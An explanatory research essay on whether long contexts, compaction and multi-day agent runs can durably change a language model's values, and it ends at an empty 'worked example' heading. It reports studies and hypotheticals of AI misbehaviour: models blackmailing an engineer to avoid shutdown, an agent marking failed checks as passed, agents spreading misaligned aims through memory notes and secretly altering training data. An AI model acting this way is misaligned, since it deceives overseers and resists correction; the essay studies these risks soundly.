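# Can long contexts and extended agent runs durably change an AI model's values?

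## What a model holds in its weights and what it holds in its context

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, then train it further to behave as they want, for example by telling the truth and refusing dangerous requests. This training is normally over by the time the public starts using the model.

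People first used AI models for short conversations, but increasingly they use them as agents. An agent takes an action, such as running code or sending a message, reads the result and continues, sometimes for days. As it works, it writes a lot of text that it later rereads. Some of that text records conclusions about the task, and occasionally about what matters most. Could conclusions about what matters most guide the model's behavior in place of its training, and continue to do so? That depends on where a model's tendencies can be held, which is either in its weights or in its context.

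### How weights and context produce an output

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. The context is the text in front of the model at a given moment. Every output depends on both. The software splits the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's numbers, and the weights determine how much each earlier token counts. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

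In symbols, the model computes

*P*(next token | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ ; *θ*)

where the *x*'s are the tokens so far and *θ* stands for the weights. During a run *θ* stays constant. Apart from the luck of the draw, then, whatever differs between a model's behaviour in the first hour and in the fiftieth differs because the text differs. A model that has "changed its mind" on day three is the same network as on day one, reading something else.

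A model's weights determine how much its context affects its choices, so it is a little misleading to picture the two as rivals. Training shapes whether a model defers to an instruction or to its own reasoning from an hour ago. Asking whether context can outweigh training therefore means asking whether the same weights produce different choices after a very long text than after a short one. A trained disposition, which is a tendency to act or judge in a certain way that training has fixed in the weights, is easiest to see in a fresh session, where there is little text to influence the model.

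Text in the context can change a model's behaviour while the weights stay the same, which is called in-context learning. Suppose a company sorts customer emails with private codes that appear in no training data. If the context contains thirty emails with their codes, a capable model will probably code the thirty-first correctly. In a new session without those emails, it can no longer do so. Researchers call each worked example a shot, and a prompt with hundreds or more of them a many-shot prompt. Google's *Long context* presents robust in-context learning as one capability that large context windows make possible.

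The thirty coded emails teach the model a skill without changing its priorities. Thirty pages of reasoning about when honesty is worth its drawbacks enter the computation in the same way, so they could in principle affect priorities too. Experiments are needed to find out whether they have a comparable effect.

### How an agent run proceeds

An agent run is a continuous stretch of work in which a model reasons, uses tools and reads the results over many steps. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes a single turn as taking in input, deciding on an action, executing it and responding. Prakash's example is an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The model works only in short bursts, and other software keeps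 the record that lets the job resume after each wait. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, call that software the harness, which runs the loop, executes the tools and manages what the model reads. Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents* that the harness might call the model thousands of times over a run of hours or days.

In each of those calls, the harness sends the model the transcript so far, and the model adds to it. The harness then sends the longer transcript in the next call. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to "working memory", as distinct from the data the model learned from. Documents, tool results, the operator's standing instructions and the model's own output all count towards the window.

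Current models also reason in writing before they act, and the software determines whether that reasoning stays in the context. With older Claude models, Anthropic's software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, so a conclusion the model reached there is lost unless it also appears in a reply or an action. From Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the context by default. If one of these models argues itself into a position early in a run, the whole argument stays in its context on every later step until something removes the text.

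Chen and colleagues also distinguish three properties that researchers often conflate. Context length is how many tokens the model can attend to at once, horizon is how many steps the task takes, and memory is whether the surrounding system keeps information from one step or session available later. These vary independently. A harness can run a task of thousands of steps through a small context window by summarising heavily, and a model with a huge window may start every session with no information from earlier ones. An experiment that shows a model one enormous document tests a long context but not a long run, so its result may not apply to long runs.

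### Window sizes and run lengths in late 2026

By late November 2026, a context window of about a million tokens was standard among the leading models. Anthropic gives that figure for all its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and the small Haiku 5.5, while many of its older models have 200,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The third-party site AI Toolbox gives 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages. The models can read much more at once than they can write, since a single response from Claude or GPT-6 Astra is limited to 128,000 tokens.

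As the number of tokens in a model's context window grows, its accuracy and recall get worse, an effect practitioners call context rot. This makes it harder to study values over long contexts, because an agent that stops acting on a principle may have lost track of it rather than changed its values.

Run lengths are harder to pin down because they depend on what one counts. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the median unattended stretch in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, and in January 2026 only about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. But a session contains many such stretches. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, gathered 57 real sessions, most of them software work, from volunteers who used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The shortest had 28 user turns and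 the longest 2,484. One session ran to 9,643 agent steps.

Teams of agents go much further. Fortune (2026) described an experiment at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, in which hundreds of agents, divided into planners, workers and judges, kept building software for days, mostly without drifting off the task. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to get its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The most fully documented case is probably Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, in which a team of Claude agents rewrote the proof in a form that a computer can check, producing about six billion tokens of output. The run started on 7 August 2026 and lasted about eleven days, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

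Six billion tokens would fill a million-token context window 6,000 times, so no agent in that run can have seen more than a small fraction of the work at once. The agents had to coordinate through much shorter records, including a searchable collection of plain-language descriptions of each theorem. A changed priority would have to be passed on through similar records to persist through a run of this size.

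These durations all differ in kind from the much-quoted "time horizon" of METR, a group that measures AI capabilities. A METR researcher explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that a time horizon is the time a human expert would need for a task, so a model with a long one could still finish quickly.

### What compaction does when the window fills

Compaction replaces the older part of a full context with something shorter, usually a summary, so that a run can continue. When the token count reaches a threshold, the harness requests a summary, drops the text it covers and resumes the run. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives a default threshold of 90 per cent of the window. A long run is compacted repeatedly, and each later summary condenses the previous one along with everything since. Of the 57 sessions Ding and colleagues collected, 42 included at least one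 compaction, and there were 169 compactions in all.

Vendors differ in what they carry forward when they compact a context. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes a summary. Developers can keep the most recent turns word for word, and can replace the default summary prompt if it drops something a later turn needs. An older default prompt, which Anthropic has since deprecated, gives a fair idea of what such a summary is meant to preserve: next steps, open questions, the user's preferences, and any promises to the user. OpenAI instead carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in an encrypted item not intended for human readers.

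Both designs bear on whether a change can last. If a model that writes its own summaries arrives at a new view of its priorities, the summary it writes determines whether that view continues, and in what words. When the carried-over item is encrypted, an outside developer cannot read it to check whether the view continues, and has to infer this from what the agent does next. A conclusion in the context lasts only if each summary preserves it, whereas trained dispositions don't depend on summaries because the weights are present in full at every call.

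### What counts as a value

A model's values can be defined operationally as what it favours when options conflict. This definition is enough to work with, and it avoids arguments over whether a model "really" has values, which can go on at length without addressing anything measurable.

To learn whether a model values honesty above finishing a task, researchers have to make it choose between them. For example, an agent whose data transfer has failed might have to either report the failure, which halts the project, or mark the transfer as complete. If the agent reports the failure in 97 of 100 trials with varied wording, then honesty outranks completion in conflicts of that sort. Asking the model which it cares about more is weaker evidence, because it can answer without giving up either one.

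Many things can change a model's behaviour without changing its values. An agent might mark a failed transfer as complete because a faulty log recorded a success. It is acting on a mistaken factual belief, and will report the failure once somebody corrects the log. Or it might leave failures out of its daily report because the client told it to list them on Fridays instead. In that case it is following an instruction, and will stop when the client withdraws the request.

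A model's manner of speaking is easy to mistake for a value. Ding and colleagues describe a model that disclaims all preferences in a fresh chat but names Python as its favourite programming language after a long coding session. They treat this as persona drift, a change during a session from the character or manner the model shows in a fresh one, without assuming that an inner state has changed. That caution seems right, because naming a favourite language requires no sacrifice and so isn't evidence of what the model would give up for something else.

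The line between belief and value blurs for moral claims. "Honesty does not matter when nobody gets hurt" is phrased as a belief but guides choices as a value would. A workable test is to fix the ordinary facts of the case, check that the model accepts them, and see whether its choice still differs from that of a fresh session. If it does, and no instruction explains the difference, the difference lies in what the model favours. Someone who thinks moral claims are facts like any others may object to this distinction, but it is still useful because better information corrects a mistaken belief and not an altered priority.

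### Four tests of durability

A change in a model's values could be real and still disappear at the next message. Durability consists of four properties, and an experimenter can test each by changing one part of the input. Let *q* be a choice between the option the model's training favours and a new one, let *c* be the long context, and let *P*(new) be the share of reruns in which the model chooses the new option.

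- **Strength**: the change wins where it conflicts with a trained disposition. In a fresh session the model mostly takes the trained option, and with the long context in front of it mostly the new one, so *P*(new | *q*) < ½ < *P*(new | *c*, *q*).
- **Reach**: the change affects unrelated tasks. *P*(new | *c*, *q*′) > ½, where *q*′ poses the same kind of conflict in work that has nothing to do with *c*.
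- **Resistance**: the change holds against reminders and counter-arguments. *P*(new | *c*, *r*, *q*) > ½, where *r* is a message that pushes back.
- **Survival**: the change outlasts compaction or a handover to another agent. *P*(new | *s*(*c*), *q*) > ½, where *s*(*c*) is whatever replaces the original context.

The cut-off of one half is only a convention. If honest reporting fell from 99 to 70 per cent, the change would fail the strength test but would still alarm anybody who relied on the agent, so the rates are more informative than the verdicts. Comparison with a fresh session is also not enough. Ding and colleagues compared real sessions with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure, and a similar control is needed here because context rot can otherwise look like a change in the model's priorities.

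Resistance depends heavily on the choice of *r*, which could be a bare restatement of a rule, a reasoned objection or an order from the person in charge. A change that withstands one of these may give way to another.

A durable change of values is a change in what the model favours under conflict that passes all four tests. A change can easily pass one or two of them, as some invented cases show.

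### Five hard cases

The verdicts below are judgements about how a reasonably well-trained model would behave, and no one has measured them.

| Case | Strength | Reach | Resistance | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent playing a role | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| An agent that has forgotten a rule | fails | fails | fails | passes, trivially |
| An agent obeying a new instruction | passes | fails | fails | passes |
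| An agent with a new factual belief | fails | passes | passes in part | passes |
| An agent that puts finishing above honesty on day three | passes | open | open | open |

A games studio has an agent voice a con artist through a week of scriptwriting. The agent lies constantly in character, but answers truthfully when the producer asks whether the script file saved properly. The role hasn't overridden the agent's trained disposition towards honesty, because the con artist's lines deceive no one. The role doesn't affect an unrelated budget request, and it ends when the producer ends it. It does survive compaction, since any decent summary will mention it. Padded figures in the budget would suggest that the dishonesty had spread beyond the role, which is what the reach test is designed to detect.

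Suppose an operator tells an agent on Monday never to write to the live customer database. Tuesday's compaction drops the rule from the agent's context, and on Wednesday the agent writes to the database. The agent's disposition to respect operators' rules played no part in this, because the context no longer contained the rule. An observer might still mistake the lapse for goal drift, an agent's departure over time from its assigned goal, or even for defiance if they saw only Wednesday's action. If the operator restates the rule, the agent follows it again. Otherwise the rule stays missing through later compactions.

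New instructions are a harder case because they do override something the model learned in training. Suppose that halfway through a software job, the client tells the agent that shipping on Friday matters more than thorough testing. The agent stops testing thoroughly, though it would still do so in a fresh session. The instruction overrides that default because training also disposed the model to follow a client's legitimate requests, so the agent's values haven't changed. The new priority applies only to this job, and the client can reverse it with one message. It survives when the context is summarized because summaries are meant to keep the user's preferences.

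The factual belief is probably the easiest of these to mistake for a change of values. Suppose an agent checking a company's network concludes from odd machine names and empty inboxes that the whole network is a simulation. It begins deleting files that it would otherwise have left alone. The belief also affects unrelated work, such as emails the agent writes carelessly because it thinks the staff are fictional, and it goes into the summary. If someone reminds the agent that destroying people's data is wrong, it will agree and keep deleting files, but it will stop if it sees convincing proof that the staff exist. The change fails the test of strength because it didn't override any trained disposition; the agent believed there was nobody to harm. The damage to the company is still as bad as if the agent had stopped caring about harm.

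The remaining case is the agent moving a hospital's records to a new system. Each time it has honestly reported a failed check, the project has stopped for hours. On the third day, it writes in its reasoning that finishing the job matters more than honesty, and it marks a failed check as passed. This case meets the strength test if the same model, given the same check in a fresh session, would mostly have reported the failure. A single false report does not establish that, because a fresh model might also file one occasionally.

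The description doesn't settle the other tests, so an experimenter would have to run them. To test reach, they could ask the agent in the same session to answer a supplier's complaint where the truth would slow things down. To test resistance, they could quote the hospital's reporting rules and see whether the agent corrects the record or defends it. Testing survival needs more care. If the summary contains only the line "mark failed checks as passed and continue", a successor that complies is following a note, much as the software agent followed its client, and may hold no preference of its own. A successor that puts completion above honesty in conflicts the note does not cover would be stronger evidence.

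The day-three agent could also be one of the other cases. It may have concluded that the check is broken, or it may have taken a manager's impatience as permission. Either would produce the same false entry in the hospital's records. To tell the cases apart, the experimenter would have to make the facts and the instructions explicit before posing the choice again.

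## The argument that conclusions reached in context could outweigh training

The hospital agent that puts finishing its task above honesty is an invented case, but some researchers expect real ones like it. In 2025 the alignment researcher Seth Herd argued that capable agents will eventually reason about what their own goals are, and may reach conclusions their developers never intended. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* starts instead with a harmful disposition that appears in only a few of a model's runs, and explains how it could become common while people are using the model. Redwood credits an earlier post by Herd, on agents with memory, as perhaps the closest precedent.

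Together the two make an argument with five premises:

1. Capable agents will reason about their own goals.
2. This reasoning will go beyond the situations their training covered.
3. Some of the resulting conclusions will conflict with trained dispositions.
4. Later steps of the run will treat those conclusions as settled.
5. Long runs give the conclusions time to spread and harden.

If all five hold, an agent late in a run could act on a conclusion in its context in a situation where a fresh session would follow its training.

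An argument with this many steps is weaker than it first seems. If each of the five premises had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 17 per cent chance of being true (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). But the argument could matter even if it described only rare runs. If one run in 100,000 went through all five stages, a model that did ten million runs a month would produce a hundred such cases a month.

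### Why an agent would reason about its goals

Herd imagines an agent nicknamed SuperClaude, which is helpful, harmless and honest when it starts work. A user asks it to evaluate a product, and it splits the job into subgoals, such as separating real reviews from fake ones. After hours of sorting, it has to recall why it was sorting, so it moves up from the subgoal to the user's request. It could then hand over the results, or it could go a step further and ask why it follows users' requests at all. Herd expects agents to stop at the request most of the time but doubts they always will.

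One objection is that questioning a goal does nothing to achieve it. An agent sent to fetch coffee fails if it decides to do something else. Training on long tasks also discourages agents from leaving them, since an abandoned task earns no reward.

Herd accepts that an agent has no reason to want its goals changed, but thinks it has a good reason to want them clarified. A model's top-level goals are implicit in its weights, so it may understand them only roughly, and misunderstanding a goal is a common way to fail at it. Herd also argues that once a model stops switching goals during training, there is nothing left to penalise, so its habit of sticking to its goals ends up barely strong enough for the situations that training included. Developers could train against reflection on top-level goals, but they also want agents to think hard about subgoals and what users mean, and there is no sharp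 line between the two kinds of thinking.

There is little direct evidence either way. In 2024, Lucassen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4-era models moved sensibly from subgoals to parent goals, which is one route to such reasoning. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment on models reasoning about their top-level goals. In Herd's own test session, Claude Opus 4.1 came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. So a model can reason this way when the subject is raised. The more important question is how often a working agent would do it unprompted.

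### Whether training holds in unfamiliar situations

An agent can reach an unfamiliar situation just by imagining it. Herd gives the example of a person about to give somebody five dollars who wonders what to do the next hundred times. An agent might go much further and ask how its values would apply if it ran the world. Its training probably contains few examples of that, so its conclusion depends on how the training generalises.

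One objection is that an unfamiliar situation shouldn't be a threat, because the model's reasoning still comes from trained dispositions. If a model has been trained to be honest, that training influences which considerations it writes down, how much weight it gives them and where it stops. Herd answers that the same weights carry the results of several kinds of training. Developers have trained the model to behave ethically, to pursue whatever task it receives and to solve hard problems by reasoning, and these can conflict over a long chain of thought. Argument alone can't determine which of them wins, but experiments on how far alignment training generalizes can help.

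The most detailed findings come from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trace this mainly to a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. That training had been enough for a chatbot, but a fairly small change, giving the model tools and having it act alone, exposed the gap. The model then seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in its first stage of training, including science fiction about how AIs behave. One sign of this is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

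Their attempts to close it had very uneven results. The rates below are averages over three kinds of dilemma, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, with the AI declining the unethical option | 15% |
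| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The last row matters most here. In its training data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. This data looks quite unlike the tests, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act), the rate was 19 per cent.

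In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. They also found that the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

Training on cases that resemble the tests can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. A model's good behaviour in familiar dilemmas is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in dilemmas it reaches through its own reasoning.

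Other results are similarly mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in audits over several turns and on larger models. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness brought broad improvements. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced this with one open model, which also became harder to push into a bad persona, but they got much weaker results with other models, perhaps because their training data was not good enough for newer ones.

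Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, is more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training carried over and some didn't. They think the successful training carried over because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. Lindsey was writing seven months later, which suggests that knowing this has not solved the problem.

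So training can still guide a model in some unfamiliar situations, and developers can make that more likely. But Kutasov and colleagues presented a model with dilemmas they had written, whereas Herd worries about situations that a model constructs for itself, with the reasoning that led there still in its context. A model might pass every test that uses prewritten dilemmas and still do badly in a situation it constructed.

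### Whether reflection would weaken trained values

An agent whose reasoning takes it far from its training might still return to its trained values and hold them more firmly. Kutasov and colleagues published excerpts in which a model reasons its way to blackmail in one case and to rejecting it in another. In the first, the model notes that using an engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but goes ahead because its assigned goal is to serve American interests and being decommissioned would end its ability to do so. After training on the advice data, a model in the same position reasons at much greater length and works through five options. It rejects blackmail and adds that people should shut down exactly the kind of AI that would blackmail its operators to avoid shutdown. The longer reasoning supports the trained value, but these excerpts are illustrative and don't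 measure the general effect of extra reflection.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considered a more extreme kind of reflection. Hubinger compared what Claude 3 Opus would want after idealised reflection, with more knowledge and more time to think, with what a median human would want. Hubinger thought it was a close call and would probably choose Claude. This is only an informed opinion, but it comes from someone who remains very worried about future models.

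Herd doubts that this optimism is safe. An agent could understand kindness and still conclude that kindness was never its real goal, because several different goals would explain its behavior so far. It might decide that "helpfulness" just means acting on earlier text in its context, which requires no humans. It might put harmlessness first and infer that it should force people to be safe. Or it might prioritize honesty and set out to spread the truth whether or not anyone is listening. Herd compares this with human development. A kind ten-year-old rarely grows into a sadist, but human brains have mechanisms for empathy that keep working as people learn and reason, and Herd argues that language models lack them.

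The argument rests on Herd's suspicion that the intended goal is no more likely than all the plausible alternatives combined. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because alternatives are easy to invent but may have very little probability even when added together. Training that explains the reasons for good behaviour should also make some of them less likely.

An agent's conclusions can conflict with its training even if it adopts no exotic new goal. Developers want agents to be honest and to finish the job, but sometimes an agent can't do both. If it thinks about this for long enough, it may decide that one matters more, and that ranking could differ from the one the same model would act on in a fresh session. It seems quite likely that some conclusions will conflict with trained dispositions in this mild way. It is much less clear that reflection would often lead a well-trained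 model to a priority its developers would find alarming.

### Why later steps might treat a conclusion as settled

An agent couldn't finish a long task if it reopened every question at every step. If it finds on Monday that a software library is broken, it shouldn't test the library again before each command on Tuesday. Relying on earlier conclusions is part of competence, so training on long tasks presumably rewards it. The argument depends on the agent treating a conclusion about values, such as "finishing matters more than honesty", the same way it treats "this library is broken".

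Testing the library again takes time, whereas the trained disposition towards honesty influences every token the model writes. An agent with a bad argument for lying in its context has a chance to reject it at every step. If the agent is usually honest, these repeated chances might correct the mistake quickly.

How much repeated checks help depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a model would accept the bad argument 10 per cent of the time on a fresh reading. It would then accept the argument in three independent readings with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But later readings include the earlier acceptance. If accepting the argument once raises the chance of accepting it again to 90 per cent, the chance of three acceptances in a row is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement, which is about how much weight a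 model gives its own earlier verdicts. If it gives them little weight, its training will keep correcting it, but if it gives them a lot, accepting the bad argument once can decide the rest of the run.

This is probably the easiest of the five premises to test. Researchers can insert a conclusion into a model's history and measure whether its choices change.

### Whether long runs let conclusions spread and harden

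In Redwood's example, an AI sometimes dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Usually it responds in some minor way. Occasionally it leaves a prominent note in a memory store to make later copies of the model care more, and those copies may add notes of their own. Eventually the concern might be strong enough to make the AI try to take power over the company, for example by secretly altering future models' training data.

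Redwood's argument depends on selection. An agent that wants to influence the distant future has much more reason to pass that aim on to its successors than an agent that merely likes tidy code has to pass on its taste. After many handovers, ambitious aims should therefore be overrepresented.

Redwood Research focuses mainly on memory that lasts across many tasks, which it distinguishes from the working memory an agent uses within a single task. But it also counts shared codebases and chat workspaces as a kind of long-term memory, and large teams of agents, such as the one that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, use these within a single run.

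A later version of Redwood's argument adds that the original misalignment could be too rare for pre-release tests to detect. It might appear only when an agent receives an unusually ambitious real-world task. The closest real precedent is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. The label seems to have spread through public posts. That shows that a strange trait can spread among copies of a model in use, but a name, like a favourite programming language, is weak evidence about values.

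One objection is that software discards the context when a run ends, and the next session starts from the same weights. Redwood itself says that a developer can almost always reset an AI to its initial state. This limits how long a change can last, but a run of several days leaves plenty of time for harm, and someone has to notice the problem before deciding to reset. Code and documents from the run may also remain for later agents to read.

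Researchers discussing Redwood's argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, raised a different objection, that selection during deployment is much weaker than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scores a great many attempts and adjusts the model's weights towards the ones that did well, whereas an idea spreads during deployment only if one agent happens to write it down and another happens to act on it.

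That is a good reason to expect deployment to change models more slowly than training does, but an idea can spread without matching the speed of reinforcement learning. Let *R* be the average number of later agents that adopt a conclusion from each agent that holds it. If *R* is 0.8, about a tenth as many agents hold the conclusion after ten rounds of handovers as at the start. If *R* is 1.2, about six times as many do. Whether the conclusion spreads or dies out depends on whether *R* is above or below one, and nobody seems to have measured it.

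For an agent working alone, *R* can't exceed one, because each stretch of its run has only one successor. The agent can keep a conclusion or lose it at each summary, but the conclusion can't multiply. Redwood's argument therefore applies much more strongly to teams of agents than to a lone agent on a long task.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes how to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. A similar method for deployment would let the two sides compare measurements.

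Herd suggests that an agent's priorities could harden, like a liquid becoming solid. An agent with several open-ended goals may notice that they compete for its time, and that it could later change its mind and drop any of them. It then has a reason to rank them and protect the ranking from its future self. Herd once hoped this hardening would lock in good values, but now doubts that it would happen by default before the agent re-examined them. An agent about to fix its priorities permanently would first want to be sure they were right, and that could start the re-examination Herd is worried about.

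Redwood calls the risk "currently speculative" and had seen no clear example of it when it made the argument. According to the later version, consistent, deliberate misalignment of this kind is still quite unlikely in current models, because they are not reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning. Future models may not have these limits, which would remove one of the main reasons for reassurance.

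### What would count against each premise

All five premises are empirical, although the third also depends on a definition. An agent that reports failures less often after long reflection could be abandoning honesty or interpreting it differently. Researchers can avoid having to decide which by comparing its choices with those of a fresh session.

| Premise | Result that would count against it |
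|---|---|
| Agents reason about their own goals | In a large sample of long runs, agents almost never question their goals, even when instructions conflict or the task is stuck |
| The reasoning goes beyond training | The situations agents imagine closely resemble ones their training covered |
| Some conclusions conflict with training | After long reflection on their priorities, models choose the trained option as often as fresh sessions do |
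| Later steps treat conclusions as settled | Removing an earlier conclusion from the transcript makes no difference to later choices |
| Conclusions spread and harden | Choices return to the fresh-session rate as a run continues, and other agents in the team don't adopt the conclusion |

The first of these tests is becoming harder to trust because it relies on reading what agents write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model can also think about its goals without writing anything down, finding no such thinking in its transcript would be weak evidence that none occurred.

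## How evidence in a long context adds up against a trained tendency

The five premises do not specify how much text it would take to outweigh a trained disposition. Researchers have measured this in a simpler case by filling a context with examples of a behaviour that training made unlikely and counting how many it takes before the model adopts it. The counts follow fairly regular curves, and elementary probability theory explains much of their shape. The curves are harder to apply to a conclusion that an agent reached by itself, because one conclusion is not much like several hundred examples.

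### How examples shift the odds

Suppose a model that finds a failed check can either report it or hide it, and in a fresh session it hides about one in a million. Then its context fills with examples of an assistant hiding failures. Each example is more probable if the assistant in this text hides failures than if it reports them. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the new odds:

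odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the assistant hides failures than if it reports them. An example with a ratio of two doubles the odds that the assistant hides failures.

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, are easier to work with. Even odds have log-odds of 0, odds of one in a million are about −13.8, and doubling the odds adds 0.69. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, each independent piece of evidence adds an amount to the total. In this picture, training sets the total at the start of a session, and the context then raises or lowers it.

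There is some reason to expect language models to behave this way. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of writer, and it predicts better if it takes account of which kind produced the text so far. Later training makes an honest, helpful assistant the default writer, but text that looks like another writer's work can still shift the predictions. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested models from five families after only the first stage of training, and found that larger models revised their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem. This doesn't mean that a model carries out the calculation internally, but the picture is useful as long as the model's behaviour follows the curve that the calculation gives.

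### Two formulas for the curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the picture into a formula. After *n* shots of one behaviour, the probability the model gives to another response of the same kind is

*p*(*n*) = [ρ₁ · P₁^(K*n* + 1) + ρ₀ · P₀^(K*n* + 1)] / [ρ₁ · P₁^(K*n*) + ρ₀ · P₀^(K*n*)]

Here ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the prior probabilities, before any examples, of the demonstrated behaviour and the alternative, respectively. P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of such a response under each. K is a learning efficiency, which allows one shot to count for more or less than one ideal update.

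The formula is an average of P₁ and P₀, weighted by how probable each behaviour is after *n* shots. The log-odds between those weights are ln(ρ₁/ρ₀) + K*n* · ln(P₁/P₀), so every shot adds the same amount.

Arora and colleagues first tried this on small models trained from scratch on artificial text. The text came in equal shares from five sources, and the fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be. They then fitted several formulas to the first 5 per cent of each learning curve and used them to predict the rest. The Bayesian formula was off by about 5 per cent of the average value, and the next best, a power law, by about 6 per cent.

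The Bayesian formula's advantage disappeared on real models. Across seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, it had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.164 and 0.168 for two power laws. Arora and colleagues accept that fits like these can't prove that models are Bayesian learners. Their comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training is more informative. The training had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples in the prompt, the fitted probability still rose to its maximum.

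Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allowed for shots that lose value as they pile up. For *N* shots, their formula is

log-odds = *b* + γ · *N*^(1−α)

where *b* is the log-odds with no examples, γ is the strength of the evidence and α, between 0 and 1, is how quickly extra shots lose value. With α at 0 the shots add up in a straight line, as they do for Arora and colleagues. With α at 0.5 the gain grows with the square root of the number of shots. The form comes from earlier findings that the benefit of the *n*th example shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−α). Adding up those shrinking benefits gives *N*^(1−α).

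Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of shots at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than not:

*N*\* = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α))

This is the same cut-off of one half as in the strength test.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with five personas that training suppresses, including a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 questions with a persona's answers, then asked whether a given statement was something it would say. As the number of examples increased, its answers changed slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover point *N*\*. Two other small models gave similar results. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama began to match the personas after only a few examples.

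They also tested whether the starting point and the evidence are separate. They used activation steering, which pushes a model towards a trait by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations. Steering adds a term *a* · *m* to the log-odds, where *m* is the size of the push and *a* is its effect per unit. As the formula predicts, moderate steering mostly shifted the learning curve sideways, as if it had changed the prior. Very strong steering instead pushed answers towards chance.

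The outcome measured in these experiments is a weak test of values, though. The model can say yes to "is this something you would say?" without giving anything up, and it could treat 128 answers in one voice as a request to continue in that voice. The experiments are much clearer evidence of how examples add up than of a change in what the model chooses when values conflict.

### A worked example

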